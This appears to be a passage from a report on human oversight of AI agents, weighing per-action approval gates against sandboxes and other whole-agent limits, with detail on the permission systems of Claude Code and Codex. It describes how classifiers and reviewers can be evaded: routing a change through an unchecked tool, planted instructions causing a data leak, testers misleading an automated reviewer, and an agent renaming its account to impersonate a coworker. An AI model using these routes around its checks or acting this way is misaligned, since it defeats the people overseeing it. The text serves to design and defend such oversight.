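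The details of a command can matter more than its name. Kubernetes can run several copies of the same program, and one command sets how many. An agent can use that command to reduce five copies to four, which saves a little computing power, or to zero, which takes the service offline. Podala Narasimha's sample rules therefore refuse any request to go to zero.

For the same reason, Surapani and colleagues want checks to cover the object, recipient, file path and amount in each request. A $60 refund to the card that paid for the kettle is routine because the money returns to the account it came from, but a $60 transfer to a bank account named in the complaint could go to anyone and is likely fraud. The target also matters for deletions. Deleting one resolved ticket loses little, while deleting the customer's account might remove years of orders and any warranty that depends on them.

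Even the full details of one request may not be enough, as with the twelve $90 refunds that each passed the shop's rule. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, which can leak the file. A gate checking the email would have to take the earlier read into account.

Spain's data protection authority has published simpler guidance on this problem, as Nannini and colleagues report. Under its "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes autonomous action that affects individuals. The guidance adapts earlier security advice from the programmer Simon Willison and from Meta. The shop's agent plausibly does all three, since it reads a stranger's complaint, looks up a name and address and sends money. If an employee typed in the order number instead, the agent could send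 the same refund to the same customer's card without reading any untrusted text, and the rule would not require oversight.

Such distinctions make rules more accurate but harder to write. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. Podala Narasimha's sample code contains an apparent mistake. According to the table of environments, an agent may restart a program in development without asking. But the sample rule for restarts applies only to parts of the system whose names begin with "prod-", and the software refuses anything that no rule permits. The software would therefore block a restart in development, even though an engineer could approve the same restart on the live system. The samples are only illustrations, and this mistake makes the rules too strict, but a similar one that made them too loose could let an agent change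 a live system unchecked.

Podala Narasimha also acknowledges that a policy can forbid actions known to be dangerous but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, an agent might restart the right program, in the right environment and with approval, when the fault is in a database that the restart does not affect.

### Which of these texts bind anyone

Neither the research papers nor IMDA's framework is binding. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as "guidance" in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A company can make a list of critical actions binding on itself, as Dayos did with its tiers, or write the list into a contract with a supplier.

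The EU AI Act is binding law, but its oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system qualifies as high-risk through its intended use, either in a regulated product or in one of eight listed areas. Nannini and colleagues class a recruitment agent that screens and ranks applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary customer service agent, even one that issues refunds, unless it is part of decisions about credit or insurance.

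Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor, intervene in and interrupt high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues stress that this oversight must be effective while the system is in use, not merely possible by design. They conclude that a provider needs infrastructure that assigns a level of oversight to every proposed action and records the responsible person's decision. Surapani and colleagues read the Act more narrowly, as prescribing outcomes such as oversight and traceable records but leaving the architecture to the provider.

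The narrower reading better fits what the Act expressly demands, because Article 14 contains no list of actions and no general rule that a person must approve each one. But the Act also requires that people be able to intervene, and a stop button does not help once a payment has gone through or a rejection letter has arrived. Effective oversight of some high-risk agents will therefore probably require a check before irreversible actions.

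The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, expected enforcement to begin that August. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has since delayed the rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to a shop in the EU whose agent handles customers' names and addresses. The Spanish rule of 2 is one authority's guidance on complying with the GDPR, so a shop that ignores it does not automatically break the law. But the shop is still responsible for what its agent does with personal data, and would have to explain why it let the agent read strangers' messages, look up addresses and send money without supervision.

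## Arguments for checking by action type and for limiting the whole agent

A company that has listed its agent's critical actions still has to decide which ones to check. The usual argument for checking by action type is that checks take money and attention, so a company should use them on the actions where mistakes would do the most harm. People who prefer to limit the whole agent doubt that anyone can reliably identify those actions, or that the person approving them will keep paying attention.

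### What a gate saves

Consider all of an agent's actions of one type, such as payments. Let *p* be the share of them that are harmful and *L* the loss from each harmful one. A gate catches a share *h* of the harmful actions, which is its catch rate, and each check costs *c*. Over a thousand actions, the gate stops 1,000 × *p* × *h* harmful ones, each of which would have cost *L*, and the checks cost 1,000 × *c*. Dividing both sides by a thousand gives a rule for when the gate pays:

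*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful (*p* = 0.5%), the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions (*h* = 0.6), and a check costs 50 cents. If a harmful payment loses $1,000, the gate saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $3.00 per payment, six times the price of the check. If a harmful file edit loses $2 because someone has to restore the old version, the gate saves an average of $0.006 per edit, and the check costs about 83 times that. With these numbers, a gate pays only if a harmful action would cost more than about $167.

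The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A check is worthwhile only if it can change what happens next by enough to justify checking.

Fifty cents is a plausible price for one human approval. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed volunteers as they answered approval prompts. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the design of the prompt. If a reviewer costs $54 an hour, a 33-second decision costs about 50 cents, not counting the time the reviewer needs to get back to other work.

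The share of harmful actions is harder to estimate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three different reviewers and label 125 actions proposed by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Their estimates of *p* would differ by a factor of two, and real reviewers might disagree as much.

The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. If a gate wrongly stops one harmless action in ten and each stop costs $5 in lost work, these false blocks add about 50 cents per action. This doubles the gate's cost and raises the break-even loss to about $333.

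Delay is another omission, and it can count for or against a check. A decision may take the reviewer 30 seconds, but the agent may wait all afternoon for the reviewer to see the request. But mistakes found late also take time to fix. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes people dealing with an agent's mistakes by rereading its history from the beginning, diagnosing the error, correcting it and having the work redone. A check at step five can avoid the need to redo steps six to thirty, even if none of those steps would have done lasting harm.

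Finally, some losses, such as one that would close the business, are too large to treat as part of an average. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A human check against such a loss is worth keeping even if it seldom finds anything.

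### When the reviewer gets tired

The example so far assumes a catch rate of 60% however many prompts the reviewer answers. Suppose instead that the rate falls as prompts increase, and that the shop's agent makes 20 payments and 380 file edits a day. If only the payments have a gate, it prevents an average of $60 in losses a day. If the edits have one too, the reviewer answers 400 prompts, and the catch rate might fall to 20%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a proportionally similar fall, from about 17% to about 5% over a session. At 20%, the payment gate prevents only $20 in losses a day, and the edit gate prevents 76 cents. Adding the edit gate therefore loses the shop almost $40 of protection a day, which would leave it worse off even if the 380 extra checks were free, and they cost $190.

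Turan's paper works this out in more detail. A language model gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, those at or above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the rest run. Dangerous actions can get through because the score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired. The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. At the *n*th prompt, reliability is

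*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried three capacities and looked for the threshold that let the least danger through.

| Prompts before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
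|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result comes from modelling, not from observing people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. When Turan assigned penalties to misses and false alarms without accounting for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. The safest shares in the table are also no guide for a real shop, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels. If one action in 200 is harmful, the safest share is probably much lower.

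Some evidence from real reviewers supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by agents approved more of it as they gained experience. Their approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. They may have become careless, or may have learned that the code was usually good.

Reviewers also seem to weigh the effort of checking against the likely harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is a rational choice when careful review takes effort and the harm from a missed defect feels remote. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described adjusting their scrutiny to the stakes, their time and their confidence in the AI. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. If reviewers do work this way, the number of prompts is only part of the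 problem, because a payment request also looks less important among 380 harmless edits than it would alone.

This is a good argument against asking a person to approve every action, but not against a sandbox, which doesn't require anyone's approval. It is also weaker when a model does the checking, because a classifier doesn't get tired and each check is cheap. If a check cost one cent and caught 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands, it would be worth its cost once a harmful action would lose about $2.25, rather than $167. Checking nearly everything would then make sense, as long as the classifier rarely blocked safe actions.

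Security engineers have long recommended a similar approach called complete mediation, in which a system checks every attempted access at the moment of use instead of trusting whoever holds a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues apply this principle to agents because an agent splits up roles that used to belong together. The user sets the task, the model chooses the action and the software holds the credential. A valid credential therefore shows that the agent can issue refunds, but not that anyone wanted a particular refund. Software can check every action, and a person can then review the few where a mistake would be serious.

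### The case for limiting the whole agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a design decision, separate from the agent's skill and tools. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while one that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with an agent that helps write a research report.

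| Level | User's role | Who does what on the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarizes on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
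| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read a log and press an emergency off switch |

A single level has the advantage that outsiders can test it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would test the agent before issuing one. If the developer then gave the agent a tool that could change a database, the certificate would be invalid until the developer renewed it. A list of gated actions has no such trigger, so someone has to notice that the new tool needs a gate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

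The levels still require someone to decide which actions need a check. At level 4, the agent asks before consequential actions, which is itself a check by type of action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to determine which actions are consequential, and they list rubber-stamping among the open questions. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers add help until it passes a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much damage it does in the runs that fail.

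A single scale can also give very different agents similar ranks. Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on one scale of autonomy because it hides how much authority an agent has, how long that authority lasts and how directly its actions affect the world. They point out that a narrow coding agent, whose changes a person can test and compare with the old version, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that clicks through someone's account.

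In a 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the lower levels of their scale, the developer decides which functions exist and can, for instance, block all contact with third parties. An agent that writes new code can give itself functions that the developer never considered. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product descriptions against 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over control. The review doesn't count incidents, so it is better evidence that these risks grow than of how much they grow.

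Coding agents now write and run code all day, so the meaning of "beyond limits set in advance" matters a great deal. Code that runs in a sandbox without a network connection stays within such limits, but the same code on a live server with an administrator's password may not. On this reading, the paper argues for a firm boundary around the agent. It does not rule out gates inside that boundary, and it favours semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

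Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give another reason not to rely too heavily on any human check. They draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who supervise machines for long periods lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. A night's rest may cure a reviewer's fatigue, but it won't restore skills that have gone unused for a year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore want developers to add friction at strategic points, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. Their argument applies both to approval at every step and to approval by action type. Once someone has set up a sandbox properly, it limits the agent whether or not anyone is alert.

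### Four objections to gates on action types

A gate on payments is useful only if the software can recognize a payment. That is easy when the agent calls a refund tool, because the call specifies the operation and the amount. Zhu and Cai note that the meaning of a click in a browser depends on the page layout, on timing and on state that the software may not see. A shell has the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompts were uninformative because they showed commands rather than their effects. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains. *CAGE* (2026) mentions a stress test in which an agent could avoid its permission classifier by making the same change through a tool that the classifier did not examine.

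The best reply is to put the gate where the effect happens. If the payment service holds every refund for approval, it doesn't matter whether the request came from the refund tool or from a script using the same key. Zhu and Cai also recommend using structured tools wherever they are adequate, with the browser as a fallback under the same rules. Putting the gate in the service works for payments, email and other services that can refuse a request. It works less well for files on the machine where the agent runs, because no outside service controls the agent's access to the disk. The shop needs a sandbox or a good backup for those files, so the objection holds against gates used alone.

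Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, even without an attacker. In an example from *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an agent that divides up a mobile network's capacity gives the emergency services slightly less priority each time. Every change passes its check, but the emergency services' connection then takes longer to recover than the rules allow. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one class of privacy rules, no monitor that watches single runs can catch a violation without also raising false alarms. In its example, a calendar assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the reason for an appointment affects which times the assistant offers, each offer looks harmless, and only a comparison of two runs reveals the leak.

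A gate can meet part of this objection by showing the reviewer the combined result of the steps so far. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that does this. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine in an ordinary prompt. The new prompt quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

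Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four prompt designs, made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt, 43.3% when the exact details of the action were added, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with the combined statement. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the facts. The combined statement only rearranged the facts in the log, and after adjustment its effect compared with the log could have been anything from a fall in approvals of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers did no better with the statement than with the log.

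A cap on the total is simpler for money, where a daily limit of $500 would stop the run of $90 refunds. Surapani and colleagues nevertheless list limits on accumulated actions among the main gaps in current systems. Some totals are also hard to measure, such as how much a series of emails reveals about a customer.

The third objection is that the damaging choice may come long before the action that a gate stops. Similarly, Ekelhof found that commanders settle many targeting decisions before a pilot takes off. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on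 it. A language model made these judgments, so the exact figures may be off. In 37 of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

A late gate can still catch an early error. For example, a manager who sees the complaint and the order beside the refund request can notice that the order is the wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question through the company's chat. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A gate on changes to user accounts could have stopped the renaming, even though the bad plan came first.

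That reply fails when no critical action follows. Most of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined were attempts to answer research questions, and the harm was a wrong answer that a person might believe. A payment gate would not catch it. Three other controls would have addressed most of the errors: an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence, a statement of the task fixed at the start, and fresh checks of the agent's assumptions against the actual state of the files or website. A company could require such a review at the planning stage for work where the analysis is the product.

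The last objection is that a gate covers only the types of action that someone foresaw. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions and failures, because developers build agents to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. The natural reply is to refuse, or send to a person, anything no rule permits, as the AWS gateway does with tool calls. A new tool then stays blocked until someone classifies it. But this default causes more prompts and false blocks, which brings back the problem of the tired reviewer. It also doesn't help when an agent uses a permitted action in an unforeseen way, such as sending a customer a polite email that commits the shop to a replacement it can't supply.

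Limits on the whole agent protect better against unforeseen mistakes than checks by action type do, because a spending cap or a time limit applies whatever the mistake is. But setting these limits also takes foresight, because someone has to decide in advance which services the agent may reach.

### Using both designs

Several recent proposals treat the two designs as separate settings on the same system. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), one setting determines which actions an agent may take part in, and another determines how independently it may take them. The second has five levels, from only observing to acting and delegating to other agents. A support agent might be allowed to take part in refunds, for example, but only at the level where a person confirms each one. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for separating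 the settings. Developers decide whether an agent needs a person's approval for an action, but that approval doesn't affect whether the action can be undone, which depends on the action itself.

Under the cost rule, limits can reduce the need for checks. If the payment service refused any payment above $100, a harmful payment could lose at most $100. Checking each payment would then save 30 cents but cost 50 cents, so the shop could stop checking payments, as long as it also capped the daily total. Checks matter more where a limit would block the work itself. A shop can't set a useful maximum on how much harm an email may do, so it has to either check the messages or accept the risk.

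A limit can also apply to the reviewer's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores an agent by the value of its work minus a penalty for the attention it uses, and caps the number of questions it may ask. Questions the agent could have answered itself count more against it. Asking a shopper for an unstated size preference is reasonable, but asking for a price listed on the product page wastes the shopper's time. The cap covers questions the agent chooses to ask, and a company would be unwise to count required approvals against it. Even so, fewer needless questions would leave the reviewer more attention for reviewing payments.

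UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, uses an agent that publishes grades to show why a company may need several layers of control. The first two are permission rules and a sandbox, but the operating system, which enforces the sandbox, "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one." A third layer, which the developer has to write, asks a person to approve the exact grades and recipients. In the slides' sample code, that approval expires after 15 minutes and becomes void if any of the grades change. Work that stays on the agent's machine and is easy to reverse needs no approval, while deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

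Each layer also needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A shop that adds a delivery service to its support agent would have to open a connection in the sandbox, issue a scoped key and decide whether booking a courier needs a gate. If it skips the last step, the agent may be able to spend money on couriers when no one has assessed the risk.

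## Permission settings in coding agents

Current coding agents use both gates and whole-agent limits. Claude Code relies mainly on gates and offers an optional sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies mainly on a sandbox, with a gate for actions that would reach outside it.

Suppose the shop's programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent reads the checkout code, edits it and runs the tests. It then pushes (copies) the fix to the shop's repository, the shared store of the code and its earlier versions. Finally, it tries to deploy the new version to the live website.

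### Claude Code's modes

A permission mode determines which actions run without someone approving them first. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six.

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus editing, moving and deleting files in the project | Changes the programmer will review afterwards |
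| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands, but no edits until a person approves the plan | Studying code before changing it |
| Auto | Whatever the user's rules and the classifier let through | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user or the software has approved in advance; everything else fails | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines |

In Manual mode, the programmer has to approve the edit, the test run, the push and the deployment. Accept edits mode removes the prompt for the edit, on the assumption that the programmer will read the changes later. It also lets the agent delete project files, which is riskier because a file that nobody had saved to the repository may be impossible to recover.

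A few prompts remain even in bypass permissions mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code still asks before running a command that would delete the user's home folder or the root of the disk, and allow rules cannot turn off this prompt. A recent version lets users turn it off through a setting with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS" in its name. The check looks for two deletion commands and can miss some uses of them, and other commands can delete the same folders, so Anthropic also recommends a sandbox.

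Plan mode moves the check to the start of the work. The agent explores the code and writes a plan, which the programmer can send back, approve and then review each edit, or approve and switch to auto mode. With the last option, one approval replaces the routine prompts for the rest of the job. The programmer can catch a bad approach before the agent has changed anything. However, the plan may say "deploy the fix" without naming the server, and Anthropic's page does not specify whether the classifier, when it later reviews the deployment, counts approval of such a plan as consent.

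Claude Code does not enforce the block on edits during planning if the programmer started the session in a terminal with bypass permissions available. In that case, it only tells the agent not to edit.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles the matter.

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, lets the action run. Claude Code suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run any code at all, such as one covering every Python command.
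2. Reads and edits inside the project pass. The exceptions include edits to files that hold the repository's internal records, the shell's startup commands or the agent's own settings. Claude Code also asks the user about the agent's first read outside the project.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the job.

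In the example, the edit passes at step 2. The tests run at step 1 if the programmer has a rule for them. Otherwise they go to the classifier, as do the push and the deployment. By default, the classifier lets through an ordinary push to the project's own repository and blocks a deployment that the programmer did not ask for.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages to save time and money. First, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

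The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning or explanations, because an agent could argue that a deletion was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. Tool results are missing too, so text planted on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. (A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.)

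This restricted view can leave the classifier without information it needs. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. To fill one such gap, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before a command that might discard work and passes the result to the classifier.

In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions, instead of Claude Code sending a separate request for review. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it. But Anthropic's page describes the restricted view only for requests that Claude Code itself sends, and does not specify what the server-side reviewer reads.

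### What auto mode blocks

Anthropic sorted its original block rules, more than twenty of them, into four groups.

- **Destroying or leaking data.** Examples are deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the company and force-pushing, which overwrites the repository's history.
- **Weakening security.** The agent may not turn off logging, install a login key that would let someone back in later, or change its own permissions.
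- **Crossing trust boundaries.** This group covers running code from unknown sources, searching a machine for usable passwords and sending data to a service the user never named.
- **Bypassing review or affecting other people.** The agent may not deploy to a live system or change resources it shares with others.

The list has since grown much longer and more specific. For example, the agent is not allowed to approve its own proposed code changes or disable a test that guards a login page. But Anthropic has also removed pushing directly to the main version of the code from the fourth group, and the classifier now allows it by default. A company that wants a person to approve those pushes has to add an ask rule.

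A user can override most blocks by clearly asking for the action. Anthropic's *auto mode config* says that "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user can also add a restriction. If they write "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until they lift the restriction. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction can be lost if the message that stated it is removed. A deny rule is safer because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

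Only one built-in rule, the one against sending sensitive data outside, is a "hard deny", which neither the user's request nor any exception can override. To send the data anyway, the programmer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own hard denials, and they may need to, because a developer's personal exception can override an ordinary block the company has added.

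Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either limit.

An agent in an automated run usually has nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended such a run at the same thresholds, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action fails and the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying variations of the blocked action, and the classifier has to catch every harmful one.

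### The new default of August 14, 2026

Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions altogether but still recommended running it in an isolated environment. Manual mode remained the default.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It argued that people were approving prompts out of habit and that, in its tests, the classifier had caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers had. It also wanted agents to work for hours without stopping. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though the most productive programmers may have been quicker to turn it on.

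At first, enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through cloud providers such as Amazon still had to opt in to auto mode. In versions current by late November, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and provider. Automated runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions at organizations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Anthropic has since begun extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

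Anthropic has also changed its advice on isolation, which its documentation now describes as optional for auto mode, with a sandbox or container as extra protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether auto mode checks by action type

Many of auto mode's rules name a type of action, such as a deployment or a change to someone's access. But the classifier's decision also depends on where data is going, who owns what the agent would delete, and whether the user asked for the action, so it can allow a command in one case and block the same command in another.

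If action types describe what an action does, then its destination and effect are part of its type. Pushing code to the shop's private repository saves the programmer's work, while pushing it to a public repository publishes it. Both commands begin with `git push`, so a rule that treated them alike would be sorting actions by the wording of the command, not by type. A command can also avoid a rule about wording by accident. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing in a named folder.

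The classifier allows a force push that the programmer requested and blocks one that the programmer didn't request. Both destroy the same history, so the difference depends on consent rather than the type of action. This is closer to the Pentagon's distinction between a target that an operator selected and one that the weapon selected. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a cluster of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't specified which job to delete, and the one the agent selected could have been someone else's. Auto mode is designed to block that deletion.

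Auto mode therefore checks actions by type, and for the types classed as dangerous it also checks whether a person chose the particular action. The second check seems harder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

Auto mode is a whole-agent setting in terms of who does the checking, since a single switch gives all these decisions to one classifier. A programmer who trusts the classifier with test scripts but wants to approve deployments in person has to write ask rules for the deployment commands, and those rules have the weakness that Anthropic describes. But the outcome still depends on the action. Auto mode allows the push and blocks the deployment, while a step limit would stop both at the same point.

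Auto mode's classifier checks actions against block rules, so an action that matches none of them apparently runs, whereas the AWS gateway refuses any action that no rule permits. The block rules are written in ordinary prose, so the classifier can apply them to unforeseen cases. Some are deliberately broad, such as one that covers deleting any resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it and the user didn't name it. Still, a new kind of harmful action is more likely to get through the classifier than the gateway.

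### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, describes two settings that work together. The sandbox determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask. The sandbox has three levels:

- **Read-only** lets Codex look at files but not change them.
- **Workspace-write** lets it edit files and run commands in the current project, with no network access unless the user turns it on.
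- **Full access** removes the sandbox.

The usual approval policy for OpenAI's Codex, called "on-request", makes it ask for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. If the policy is set to "never", Codex works within its limits without asking.

With workspace-write and on-request approval, Codex could read the checkout code, fix it and run the tests without a check, as long as the tests didn't need the network. It would have to ask before pushing or deploying the fix because both need the network. Codex also keeps the repository's history folder read-only, so recording the fix there appears to require approval too. OpenAI recommends this combination only for projects under version control, where earlier versions are available, and recommends read-only access for other folders. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, Michael Bolin of OpenAI still describes a sandbox that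 limits access to files and the network.

Codex used to offer a policy, called "untrusted", that was closer to asking about every action. It let known-safe reads run but asked before commands that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had retired the policy by the end of August. Teams can still write rules that require a person to approve certain commands, such as every `git commit`. OpenAI has thus made the sandbox boundary the standard check and approval of particular commands optional.

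Connected apps are an exception because they act outside the sandbox. Codex relies on Model Context Protocol labels for their tools. A tool labeled destructive always needs approval, even if its maker also labels it read-only.

### Auto-review

By default, a person answers Codex's approval requests, but users can let a second agent do so. OpenAI introduced this option, called Auto-review, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that frequent prompts had led users to choose full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they didn't understand. They also wanted to separate doing the task from approving actions, because an agent that is trying to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), OpenAI added a command-line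 option in August that lets users turn on Auto-review without editing the settings file.

Auto-review checks only the actions that would otherwise have gone to a person. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

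The reviewer grades each request by risk. It approves low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them, requires enough evidence of user authorization as well for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Like Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer is meant to stop leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security and destructive actions that are hard to reverse.

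The two reviewers see different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it could check who owns job 123, where Anthropic's classifier would have to guess. But it can also see persuasive messages from the agent and instructions planted in tool results. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user hadn't approved, though they don't say whether the extra material was the cause.

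Codex also handles repeated denials differently, ending the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse.

### The two agents side by side

The table shows the default behavior on a programmer's own computer, before anyone adds rules. "Classify" means a model decides. Codex is in workspace-write mode with on-request approval.

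| Action | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto | Codex, person reviews | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Ask | Classify; ask about the home folder and similar locations | Allow in the project; ask elsewhere | Allow in the project; classify elsewhere |
| Network access | Ask | Classify; requests that only read normally pass | Ask | Classify |
| Publishing code | Ask | Classify; pushes to the project's own repository normally pass | Ask, because a push needs the network | Classify, because a push needs the network |
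| Production changes | Ask | Classify; refuse deployments the user didn't request | No separate rule; ask if the change needs the network | No separate rule; classify if the change needs the network |
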